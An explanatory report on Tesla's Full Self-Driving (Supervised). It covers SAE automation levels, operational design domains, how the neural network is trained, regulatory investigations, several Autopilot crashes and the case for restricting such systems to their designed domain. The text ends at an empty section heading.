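# Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on public roads: how it works, how it is regulated, and the risk of operating without a strict domain limit

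## What Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is, and what a domain limit means

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is a driver assistance system that the American carmaker Tesla sells for its electric cars. It steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways, city streets and rural roads. A person in the driver's seat must watch the road constantly and take over when the system makes a mistake. That person remains the driver and is responsible for the car throughout the trip.

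The driver enters a destination in the navigation and switches the system on. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, the system then steers, accelerates, brakes, chooses lanes and handles junctions. They say that on most trips the car reaches its destination without any help. The driver's job is to keep watching the road, understand what the car is doing, and take control instantly if it hesitates or meets something it handles badly.

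Many carmakers sell assistance systems that also steer and control speed, but often restrict them to approved roads, mostly motorways. Tesla lets drivers switch on FSD (Supervised) almost anywhere. Tesla, its critics and several governments have long argued over whether this is a good idea.

### Who drives, who watches

Most of the terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016. SAE is an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. The document is a classification and imposes no requirements.

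J3016 defines the *dynamic driving task* as the moment-to-moment "operational and tactical functions required to operate a vehicle" on a road. SAE lists six: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures. The task does not include deciding where to go or when to leave.

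Monitoring and responding are together called *object and event detection and response*, and they account for a good part of what makes driving difficult. They involve detecting, recognising and classifying things on and around the road, preparing to react, and then "executing an appropriate response to such objects and events". If a child steps out from between two parked cars, for example, this includes noticing a shape, recognising it as a child who may keep walking, and braking in time.

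*Fallback* is the job of either continuing to drive or bringing the car to a stable stop when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions its maker built it for. SAE sorts systems into six levels according to whether a person or the system does each of these jobs.

| Level | The system, while switched on | The human | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives | No domain applies |
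| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Limited domain |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches, responds, supervises, takes over at once | Limited domain |
| 3 | Does all the driving | Need not watch, but must take over on request | Limited domain, which the system enforces |
| 4 | Does all the driving and the fallback | Is a passenger | Limited domain, which the system enforces |
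| 5 | Does all the driving and the fallback | Is a passenger | Wherever a typically skilled driver could manage |

Tesla classifies FSD (Supervised) as a Level 2 system. At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed at the same time but handles only part of the detection and response. According to SAE, there are "some events that it is not capable of recognizing or responding to", and the driver has to cover them. Under SAE J3016, the driver has four jobs: to determine whether it is appropriate to have the system on, to do whatever part of the driving the system leaves undone, to supervise the system and step in where necessary, and to take over the whole task immediately whenever the situation requires it. Besides controlling steering and speed, the system is only required to disengage immediately when the driver wants it to.

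SAE assigns roles by the design of the system, not by how people behave in the car, so a driver who stops watching is neglecting the job but is still responsible for it. A new edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September 2026 with plainer short labels. The Level 2 label now begins "Driver support for steering AND speed, with continual driver supervision necessary". SAE warns that the labels are not the definitions.

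FSD (Supervised) does not fit Level 2 neatly. It picks lanes and negotiates junctions, which is much more than "limited" detection and response suggests, and Nebot and Berrio Perez even write that it can carry out 100% of the dynamic driving task. They use an industry label for such products, "L2++", but J3016 has no such level and rules out fractional ones like 2.5. FSD (Supervised) is still Level 2 because the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and Tesla's design relies on a human who watches. The level therefore establishes who has to pay attention, but gives little indication of how capable the car is or how often it makes a mistake.

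### Inside and outside the domain

The last column of the table concerns the *operational design domain*, or domain. SAE defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These can include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions", and road features that must be present or absent, such as lane markings or a barrier between the carriageways. The manufacturer sets the domain, usually to reflect what the technology can do, though SAE notes that business considerations such as revenue and risk management can also shape it.

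Domain and level are separate, so an accurate description of a system needs both. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because hardly anything unexpected can get in their way. A Level 3 system for open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower level.

A driving feature works as designed only when every condition of its domain is met. For example, a feature might be designed for motorways in clear weather. If a driver switches it on on a motorway on a bright morning, the car is inside the domain. When the car exits into a town with crossings, cyclists and parked vans, it is outside the domain because the road is the wrong type, even though the weather is still clear. If the driver goes home along the same motorway that evening and runs into fog, the car is outside the domain because of the weather. A car can therefore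 leave the domain by moving onto a different type of road or because the weather changes on the road it is already on.

What a system must do at the edge of its domain depends on its level of automation. A Level 3 system must detect that it is about to leave its domain and alert the human to take over, early enough for them to respond. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a stable stop by itself if nobody takes over. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its domain and needs a remote operator's help to get through. If the connection then drops, neither the system nor the operator can reliably drive the car. Not every disturbance takes a car out of its domain. J3016 allows a system to continue through a short stretch of faded lane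 markings if it can compensate in another way, such as by following the car ahead.

SAE states that all Level 3 and 4 features, "unlike" those at Levels 1 and 2, monitor and enforce their domain and do not operate outside it. A Level 2 system also has a domain, but the definition does not require the system to detect the domain's boundary or stop operating there. The domain may be described only in the owner's manual. The manufacturer may also build in a technical restriction that prevents the system from operating outside its domain, which this report calls a *domain limit*.

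On the same trip, FSD (Supervised) would continue from the motorway into the town without a break, because Tesla designed it for both. In the fog, the driver may get a warning if the software detects that the cameras' view is too limited. But under J3016, the driver decides whether to leave a Level 2 system on, and Tesla largely leaves that decision to the driver.

### Three products that news reports mix up

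Tesla has put three driving products on the road, and reports about one of them often end up as evidence about another.

Autopilot is the oldest and simplest system. It mainly helps keep the car in its lane and at a set speed and distance from the car in front. It too needs a driver who watches constantly. It was not built to drive through a city. Many of the best-known Tesla crashes and lawsuits of the past decade concern Autopilot, not FSD (Supervised).

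FSD (Supervised) is the product that private owners use for whole journeys on most types of road. The name "Full Self-Driving" is confusing, and "(Supervised)" corrects it by indicating that a driver must supervise the car. SAE advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver in them, cars whose driver is not driving, and cars in which a machine does any part of the driving.

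Robotaxi is a ride service that Tesla started in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it began with a small fleet, a safety monitor in the passenger seat and staff who could watch and intervene remotely. The customer is a passenger and has no duty to supervise the driving. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in October that the US road safety regulator was reviewing a petition about speeding in school zones. The allegation concerned Robotaxi, not privately owned cars.

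FSD (Supervised) is easy to confuse with Tesla's Robotaxi service because their software overlaps. According to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, the newest version of FSD also runs in the Robotaxis. But Schock (2026), in *FSD 15 ist da*, points out that the release notes for customers do not mention autonomous driving, and that a private Tesla remains a car with a driver. Tesla runs its Robotaxis only inside areas it has chosen, but it sets no comparable boundary for private cars with closely related software, on the grounds that a person is behind the wheel.

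### From a small beta to version 15

Tesla released the system to a small group of selected owners in October 2020 as FSD Beta. In November 2022 it opened the beta to any customer in North America who had paid for it. Version 12, released in 2024, was the first to replace the hand-written driving rules with a single neural network. That spring, Tesla changed "Beta" in the name to "(Supervised)".

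*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla began releasing version 15 to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026 and plans a wider release in December. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, which are takeovers a driver needs to make to prevent a crash or similar danger. It has not published the starting rate, as Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

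In October 2025 the US regulator estimated that about 2.9 million vehicles in the country had the system. Fewer people drive with it, because Tesla charges extra for it. The company also sells it in Canada and Mexico, and since 2025 in Australia and New Zealand. Some buyers in South Korea have paid for it but still cannot use it. It is starting to become available in Europe, subject to approval by the authorities, and Schock reports that German drivers do not yet have version 15.

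### Two agencies and one question

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US road safety regulator. It can investigate suspected defects and order a manufacturer to recall its vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also a US agency, investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot impose rules.

Both are investigating a crash that shows how hard it can be to tell whether the driver or the software was in control. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. The driver had switched on FSD (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car continued straight past the end of the street at more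 than 70 mph and hit a house. A person in the house died, and the driver had minor injuries. The recovered data indicate that the acceleration came from the driver, not the software, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

The person who died had not bought the system, agreed to its terms or had any chance to supervise it. The same is true of every pedestrian, cyclist and motorist who shares a road with one of these cars. Their safety depends on the software, on the driver who is meant to catch its errors, and on where the driver uses it. Tesla sets almost no limits on where that can be, which raises the question of whether a system that needs a human backup should be usable so widely.

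## How the system drives and where it can be switched on

Tesla can offer FSD (Supervised) on almost any road because the car does not need a detailed survey of the road in advance. It works out its surroundings from camera images as it drives and uses a neural network trained on other roads to select its actions. This makes it easy for Tesla to extend the system to new places, but it also makes it hard for anyone, including Tesla, to predict how well the car will handle a particular junction.

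### From camera image to steering command

When the car turns left across oncoming traffic at a junction without a green arrow, seven or eight cameras, depending on the model, film the street on all sides. According to Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the car uses these images to build a model of its surroundings, and an onboard computer runs neural networks to decide how to drive. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which engineers set by training the network on examples rather than writing instructions as in conventional programming.

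The first stage is the *vision encoder*, which condenses millions of pixels into a much smaller set of numbers that describe the scene, such as where the kerb runs and how far away an oncoming van is. A single image cannot show whether the van is slowing down, so the network also uses the previous few seconds, which helps it account for a cyclist who has just disappeared behind the van. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that versions 13 and 14 added sound as an input and reasoning over several seconds.

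The network combines all this with the route and the car's own motion, and outputs a steering angle and a rate of acceleration or braking. Electric motors turn the front wheels and change the speed. The computation repeats many times a second with new images, so if the van speeds up, the car should wait.

Delay matters in such a loop. In release notes archived online in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), Tesla claimed a "20% faster reaction time" for version 14.3.8. Its engineers had rewritten the software that runs the network on the car's chip. Tesla did not give the reaction time, so the size of the gain is unclear. At 70 mph, a 20% cut would shorten the distance the car travels before reacting by about three metres if the original delay was half a second, or about 60 centimetres if it was a tenth of a second.

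### From written rules to one network

Earlier versions divided driving among separate software modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this classical design as a chain in which one module detects and classifies objects, another forecasts their movements, a planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. In the left turn, the first module would detect a van, the second would estimate when it will reach the junction, and the planner would apply a rule about how large a gap the car needs.

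Tesla used neural networks to recognise lanes and vehicles before version 12, but until that version arrived in 2024, its planner relied heavily on rules written by programmers. According to Tesla's release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), a "single end-to-end neural network" replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. *End-to-end* means that one network covers everything from the camera image to the driving command, and engineers train it as a whole. Tesla moved motorway driving to the same approach later that year.

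The main argument for the change is what engineers call the *long tail*, the endless variety of situations that are each rare but that a large fleet meets every day, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Programmers can write a rule for each situation they think of, but they can never cover them all. Nebot and Berrio Perez trace the idea of learning to steer from images to experimental systems of 2004 and 2016 that coped only with fairly simple motorway driving. In their view, the decisive difference since then has been scale, because large fleets now supply millions of hours of driving to learn from.

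### How the network learns to drive

Tesla has not published a full technical description of how it trains the system. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two training phases that developers of such networks commonly use.

The first is *imitation learning*. The network receives recordings of people driving and predicts what each person did with the steering wheel and pedals. When a prediction differs from what the person did, the training procedure adjusts the network's values slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the network drives roughly as those people would. It also learns habits that are hard to write as rules, such as where to sit in a lane or how to merge without forcing anyone to brake.

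The network also picks up drivers' bad habits unless engineers remove them from the recordings. It is weakest on rare hazards, because the recordings contain few examples of each and the drivers in them may have reacted differently from one another. Good drivers also seldom show how to recover from a mistake, so once the network drifts a little from what a person would have done, it can end up in a position for which it has few examples.

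In the second phase, *reinforcement learning*, the network tries actions, often in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good results. The reward can favour wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions. Engineers can simulate scenes that are too rare or dangerous to collect on real roads, such as a car cutting in abruptly. The first item in Tesla's notes for version 14.3.5, in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.6* (2026), is an upgrade to this stage of training. Before releasing a new network, developers can run it in *shadow mode*, where the software compares the network's proposed paths with recorded driving and the network does not control the car.

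Nebot and Berrio Perez think the second phase could eventually make such networks safer than human drivers, though they acknowledge that good rewards are hard to design and that simulations differ from real roads. Rewarding few interventions can also reward errors, because a driver who looks away and misses an error does not intervene. Unless something else reveals the error, it looks like good driving in the data.

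### Why its mistakes are hard to trace

If a car with the older, modular software turned in front of a van, engineers could check the modules one by one. Perhaps the car never detected the van, or detected it but misjudged its speed, or the planner accepted too small a gap. Engineers could then correct the faulty module without changing the others. Nebot and Berrio Perez count this as a strength of the modular design.

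In an end-to-end network the intermediate numbers have no such labels, and each adjustable value affects the car's behaviour in many situations. The network has no separate rule for left turns that engineers could correct. They have to add examples or change the rewards and retrain the network, which may also change how the car behaves in other situations. A driver who has learned where the car tends to go wrong may have to relearn this after an update.

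A reviewer for the Tesla news site Teslarati experienced a mild case of this when the car misread a sign as a 55 mph speed limit and accelerated so much that the reviewer took over. With version 14.2.1.25, the car misread another sign, for Route 30, and displayed a 30 mph limit, but it kept its speed. The reviewer could not tell whether it was following map data or the surrounding traffic.

Investigators face the same difficulty with more at stake. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that it would assess whether FSD accurately detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it responds to them appropriately. A modular system handles detection and response as separate steps, with a record between them. An end-to-end network combines the two, so when a car passes a red light it may be unclear whether the network failed to recognise the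 light or recognised it and drove on.

An end-to-end network could make fewer mistakes than the code it replaced, even if nobody can explain the ones that remain. But Tesla cannot show that the system suits a type of road by pointing to rules it wrote for that road, so the evidence has to come from how the car performs there.

### Cameras, maps and two generations of computer

Tesla's cars used to carry a forward-facing radar as well. In May 2021 Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without one, and its other models and markets followed. Radar measures distance and relative speed from the echo of radio waves, and it works in the dark and in most fog. However, its resolution is low, and it can confuse a stationary car with a bridge or an overhead sign. Tesla argued that cameras were more precise and that reconciling the two sensors caused needless braking. Tesla initially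 capped the speed of Autopilot's automatic steering on cars without radar and made them keep a longer following distance, but later relaxed both restrictions.

Without radar, the network has to estimate distances from images. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines cameras with radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the hardware cost of a Waymo car at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla, which helps to explain why Tesla can sell its system to private owners. But cameras tend to fail together, because low sun or fog may affect several at once, and the car has no other kind of sensor to check them against.

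FSD (Supervised) uses maps, but simpler ones than most driverless taxis need. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes [LIST]* (2022) describes the approach used before version 12, which combined features from the video with "coarse map data" about how many lanes a road has and how they connect. This let the car prepare for a lane before the cameras could see it clearly, and Tesla reported 44% fewer errors in lane layout than with the previous model. More recently, Tesla moved navigation and routing into the driving network so that the car can respond at once to a blocked road or a detour, according to its notes for version 14.2.2.5 in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.6* (2026).

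How well the system works also depends on the age of the car. Tesla introduced its Hardware 3 (HW3) computer in 2019. Its successor, HW4, which Tesla also calls AI4, followed in 2023 with more processing power and sharper cameras. Tesla-Info's *Tesla Software Release 2025.38.9* lists version 14.2 only on cars with HW4, and Faisal reports that the driving features of version 15 need it too. Two cars with "FSD (Supervised)" can therefore run quite different networks, and a safety figure for the product as a whole may not describe either car well.

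Tesla sold the package to HW3 owners on the promise that their cars would one day drive themselves. The news site Electrek (2025) wrote that Tesla had already admitted HW3 could not do this. It argued that HW4 was also approaching its limits, although the software probably still needed to become about ten times better than version 14. On an earnings call in spring 2026, however, Musk promised a "complete overhaul of the software architecture" that would run on the existing HW4 computer (TeslaMagz, *Tesla links FSD v15 on AI4 to push for unsupervised driving*).

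### Switching it on, and what switches it off

The owner needs a car with suitable hardware, in a country where Tesla offers the system, and has to pay for it. The encyclopedia article *Tesla Autopilot* describes the system as an optional subscription as of February 2026. A new car must also calibrate its cameras over its first miles of ordinary driving. The driver then enables the system in the settings and, according to the release notes on Tesla-Info, starts it by tapping a button on the screen or pressing the right scroll wheel on the steering wheel once.

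The driver can end operation at any time by braking or by turning the steering wheel firmly. Pressing the accelerator, as the driver in Katy did, instead overrides the system's choice of speed. The software can also prompt the driver to take over when it detects a fault or classifies the driver as inattentive. But a fault does not always end the drive. Tesla's notes for version 14.2.2.5 mention a better ability to "recover smoothly from degraded operation" but do not specify which faults the car can now drive through.

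In its manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla asks drivers to take particular care around blind corners and at intersections, and to pay attention to pedestrians and cyclists. Another edition adds narrow roads with oncoming cars, construction zones and complex intersections as places where the driver may have to intervene. In that edition, Tesla also warns that the system may miss objects because something blocks a camera, because of the camera's angle, or because the object is too far away or outside the area the cameras cover.

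These are warnings, and the car will still drive in such places. The table lists them alongside restrictions, which the software enforces.

| Situation | What Tesla tells the driver | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Construction zone, narrow road or complex intersection | Be ready to intervene | Allows use |
| Object outside the cameras' view | Watch the road and take over if necessary | Allows use |
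| Residue on the inside of the windscreen | Shows an alert in the car | Warns the driver |
| Bicycle rack on the tow hitch, version 15 | Use Bike Rack Mode | Drives, but does not reverse into a parking space at the destination |
| Country where Tesla has not made the system available | Not available | Blocks use |
| Car without HW4 | Version 15 driving features not available | Does not offer them |

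The firm restrictions on using the system concern the car and the country. For difficult roads, Tesla mostly gives advice, and its messages are inconsistent. The 2024 release notes told owners that the system could drive "almost anywhere" under their supervision, while the warnings about narrow roads and construction zones are in the manual, which many owners will never open. A warning may help establish who is responsible after a crash, but it protects a road worker only if the driver has read it, remembers it at the right moment and acts on it.

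### What version 15 changed

Musk had been raising expectations for version 15 for months, and his claims were so familiar that Teslarati's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says next FSD release is the one* spoke of déjà vu. According to Schock's *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (2026), the first build, 15.0.1, initially went only to recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada, and hardly any of the fleet had it when he wrote.

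Tesla says that it upgraded every part of the driving network. The most important new component is the vision encoder. Faisal reports that Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and now shares it between FSD, Robotaxi and its humanoid robot Optimus. These videos may help the system recognize objects that Tesla's cars rarely film. In the release notes, Tesla promises better recognition of road signs, small animals, potholes and debris, including chains. The car should also avoid deep standing water and choose more suitable speeds in school zones and bad weather. This list suggests that earlier versions were weaker in these areas, since Tesla would have little reason to announce improvements to something the car already handled well.

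Drivers will first notice Reality View, a moving picture of the street from a virtual camera above the car. It shows where the system intends to turn or park, and a small arrow marks the exit it will take from a roundabout. This could help a supervising driver intervene before the car makes a wrong turn. But Schock notes that generative AI fills the gaps between the camera images, so parts of the picture are guesses. Faisal adds that, according to Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, the same model draws the scene and steers the car. The picture is therefore not an independent check on what is in the road, because a pedestrian the model fails to detect may also be missing from the screen.

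The navigation now learns from the routes other Teslas take at the start and end of a trip, and Tesla plans to extend this to whole journeys. On arrival, the system can suggest several parking options and uses the owner's parking history to choose one. The car also adapts to the driver at speed cameras, which is less reassuring. It slows down for them, but Nedelea reports that if the driver overrides this twice at the same camera, the car saves the driver's preference.

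The wording of Tesla's claimed 25-fold improvement varies. In Faisal's account of the release notes, the new encoder improves the "critical intervention rate" by 25 times, while the announcement concerned the handling of safety-critical situations. These could be different measurements. The first suggests takeovers per mile on real roads. The second could come from replaying selected difficult scenes on a computer, where a large improvement might translate into a smaller one in daily traffic. Tesla has not published the baseline or a test method that would show which measurement it means. It also has not explained who decides that an intervention was critical, which requires judging whether a crash would have happened without it.

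In January 2025 Musk praised figures that volunteers had collected from their own drives. Fortune (2025) reported these as 724 motorway miles per critical intervention with version 13.2, about eight and a half times the 85 miles with various builds of version 12.5. The volunteers were not a random sample of drivers, and motorway results are a poor guide to city streets, but it is clear what the volunteers counted and on what kind of road. For version 15, Electrek has estimated about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, based on Electrek's own assumption about how version 14 performed.

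The early test drives also cannot show how often version 15 needs a critical intervention. Nedelea describes a drive of about 25 minutes by Sawyer Merritt, who posts videos about Tesla. Merritt found the car more cautious around pedestrians than version 14, and in a car park it braked for a running person before he had noticed them. When he tapped a different parking space on the screen, nothing happened, so he had to take over, select the space and switch the system on again. A drive that short would almost never include a critical intervention if version 15 goes tens of thousands of miles between them, or even a tenth of that distance.

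## How domain limits are set and enforced, and why Tesla leaves the choice to the driver

To build a domain limit, a carmaker has to define the conditions in which the system may operate, give the car a way to detect them, block the system in all other conditions, and decide what the car should do if conditions change during a trip. Tesla does this for its Robotaxis, but for FSD (Supervised) it mostly leaves the driver to decide whether conditions are suitable. The NTSB has been asking carmakers since 2017 not to leave that decision to the driver.

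### How a limit works and where it can fail

Engineers first have to turn words such as "fog" into something a car can measure. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They start from a hazard, hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace the events that could lead to it. One is that the car fails to detect the pedestrian, which can depend on rain, fog, snow, the angle of the sun, lighting and the car's speed. They then give each condition a unit and thresholds. For example, they divide fog into five classes by visibility, and the worst class begins below 60 metres.

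The domain becomes a list of comparisons, each of which compares an attribute with a set value using =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. A maker might require visibility ≥ 244 metres and speed ≤ 30 km/h. The car measures each attribute at its current time and place, and it is inside the domain only while all the comparisons hold.

Choosing the thresholds is harder than writing them down. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine theirs with a decision tree, which learns if-then rules from data, in this case simulated drives. One pair of rules covers driving faster than about 57 km/h in very heavy rain and certain light. If the fog values are visibility in metres, as elsewhere in the paper, these rules put the car inside the domain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside it when visibility is better. This is the reverse of what an engineer would choose and probably reflects quirks in the simulated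 drives. Somebody would have to catch it before a real car relied on it.

A maker can also set a domain that is wider than the system's abilities. Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph on approved motorways. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking. In February 2024 a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was distracted by the car's central screen and relied too much on the automation. The road was approved and the speed was below the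 cap, so the domain limit worked as Ford had designed it but did not prevent the crash.

To check whether it is inside its domain, a car can compare its satellite position with a map and use its cameras and other sensors to detect other conditions. Road type is easier to check because it rarely changes. Ford's hands-free mode works only on Blue Zones, the company's name for motorways that have entrance and exit ramps and meet requirements for lane width and curvature. Temporary changes are harder because a map may not show them. In March 2024, another Ford in hands-free mode was travelling at about 72 mph in a Philadelphia work zone when it hit stopped cars and killed two drivers. Signs there set the limit at 45 mph, but the map still held the usual 55. Ford's software uses the camera's reading when the camera and map disagree, but it takes the speed limit into account only if the driver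 has switched on a separate feature.

Limits on weather are harder to enforce than limits on road type. A weather service can report fog in a county, but not in the next dip in the road. The car has to detect that fog with its own sensors, which the fog may already have impaired.

Once the car has established that it is outside the domain, it can easily refuse to switch on, but the effect depends on how much of the system it blocks. Outside the Blue Zones, Ford blocks only the hands-free mode. A driver who keeps a hand on the wheel can still use BlueCruise on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph. If a driver in hands-free mode presses the accelerator and exceeds 80 mph, the software switches to the hands-required mode and keeps running. The NTSB warned that this could allow people to use the system in unsuitable conditions, though it did not contribute to either crash.

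The hardest case is when a car leaves its domain mid-trip, especially if nobody is watching the road and the car has to stop on its own. Stopping can be dangerous too. Brettin and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this unsafe under their assumptions. They argue that a car has to assess its surroundings before it can choose the least risky way to stop. At the edge of its domain, it may have to do that in conditions where its maker no longer trusts it to see properly.

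### Who confines what

General Motors (GM) sells a hands-free Level 2 system called Super Cruise. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022. The table compares them with Ford's system, Waymo's driverless taxis and Tesla's two products.

| System | Who has to watch the road | Where the software allows use | What happens at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Super Cruise | The driver | Roads GM has mapped and approved | Alerts the driver to take over |
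| Ford BlueCruise, hands-free | The driver | Approved motorways, up to 80 mph | Driver resumes steering, or continues in hands-required mode |
| Ford BlueCruise, hands-required | The driver | Most roads with suitable lane markings, up to 113 mph | Driver takes over |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | The system, until it asks the driver to take over | Approved motorways, at restricted speeds and in good conditions | Gives the driver a few seconds, then stops the car |
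| Waymo | The system | Service areas Waymo has mapped | Keeps trips inside the area and stops if it cannot continue |
| Tesla Robotaxi | Tesla, not the passenger | Service areas Tesla has chosen | Keeps trips inside the area |
| FSD (Supervised) | The driver | Almost any road in a country where Tesla offers it | May warn about poor visibility; driver takes over |

Drive Pilot and Waymo have strict limits because nobody in the car has to be watching when something goes wrong. With FSD (Supervised), Tesla relies on the driver instead of a limit. GM and Ford rely on both the driver and a limit, at least for hands-free driving, and both have widened their approved networks. GM began in 2017 with divided motorways and has since added some ordinary rural highways. A domain limit can therefore extend beyond motorways over time, but the company has to approve a road before its customers can use the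 system there.

The NTSB called Ford's restriction of hands-free driving to approved roads beneficial because it does not depend on drivers obeying the manual. It contrasted this with the Tesla vehicles in its earlier investigations, where the company had relied on drivers to choose suitable roads. But the two Ford crashes happened on approved roads and killed three people, all in other vehicles. A limit can keep a system off roads that are too difficult for it, but on the remaining roads, other road users still depend on the software and the driver.

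### What Tesla's Robotaxi areas show

In May 2025, a month before the Robotaxi service opened in Austin, Musk told CNBC that Tesla would confine it to the parts of the city it considered safest, and that the cars would drive around any junction Tesla was not confident they could handle. Tesla can therefore set limits down to individual junctions, and it considers this worthwhile when no passenger has a duty to supervise. It must also have had some idea of which junctions in Austin its software found difficult. That information would be useful to private owners in the city, who may drive through the same junctions using closely related software.

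However, Tesla's decision to limit Robotaxis to certain areas does not prove that FSD (Supervised) is unsafe elsewhere. A Robotaxi passenger is not there to correct mistakes, so the software has to be much more reliable than in a car with an attentive driver. A service area also has to suit the company's permits, charging sites and staff, so its boundary may not reflect how well the car would drive beyond it. The contrast is a serious criticism of Tesla only to the extent that private drivers fail to catch the errors the software makes outside those areas.

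### Three crashes and a request to carmakers

The NTSB's case for domain limits comes from crashes involving Autopilot. On 7 May 2016, a Model S using Autopilot at 74 mph hit a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It lists Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design allowed the car driver to use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

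Tesla's manual told owners to use Autopilot's steering only on motorways with entrance and exit ramps. US Highway 27A had ordinary junctions, and Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise traffic crossing the car's path. The driver had also used Autopilot earlier in the trip on a two-lane road with no central divider.

The car had enough information to tell these roads from motorways. It used satellite position, commercial road data and speed signs to work out the type of road and its speed limit, and Tesla classed roads as "preferred" or "non-preferred". But the result affected only how fast Autopilot would go. Autopilot allowed 5 mph over the speed limit on the two-lane road and would have allowed up to 90 mph on 27A. Tesla classed 27A as preferred, apparently because a strip of earth separated the carriageways, although trucks could still cross at a junction. Blocking Autopilot on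 all non-preferred roads would therefore not have stopped the driver from using it where he died.

After the crash, Tesla made the timing of its warnings to hold the wheel depend on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB therefore recommended that six carmakers with Level 2 systems, including Tesla, BMW and Volkswagen, restrict those systems to the conditions they had designed them for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that they had. The NTSB considered the domain as important at Level 2 as at higher levels because Level 2 systems have more limitations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, had likewise argued that systems should enforce their own domains instead of relying on users.

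The second crash is weaker support for a limit by road type. On 23 March 2018 a Model X using Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the paved wedge between a motorway and an exit. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. Tesla intended Autopilot for this kind of road, so a restriction to motorways would still have allowed its use there. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver's overreliance and distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It does not list the lack of a domain limit as part of the probable cause.

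The agency nevertheless listed the domain among the seven safety issues from its investigation, CollisionWeek (2020) reported. After reviewing this crash alongside the earlier Tesla crashes, it asked NHTSA to examine whether using Autopilot outside its domain posed an unreasonable risk.

The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 is much better evidence for a limit. A truck was crossing a highway from a farm's private road when a Model 3 using Autopilot hit it at 69 mph. Again, the trailer sheared off the car's roof and the driver died. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reported about 34 junctions and private driveways along the five-mile stretch of highway where it happened. This time, the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* included among the contributing causes Tesla's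 failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop the check that the NTSB had requested.

The Williston and Delray Beach crashes happened almost three years apart, and in both places Tesla's software let the driver use Autopilot at high speed on a road where trucks could cross. The Tesla drivers might have been inattentive without Autopilot, and both truck drivers failed to give way. But restricting Autopilot to roads entered and exited by ramps, the criterion in Tesla's own manual, would have kept it out of both crashes. Both killed the Tesla's driver. The Benavides case concerned another Autopilot crash in Florida, in 2019, which killed a person standing beside a parked vehicle.

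### Tesla's answer, and the NTSB's

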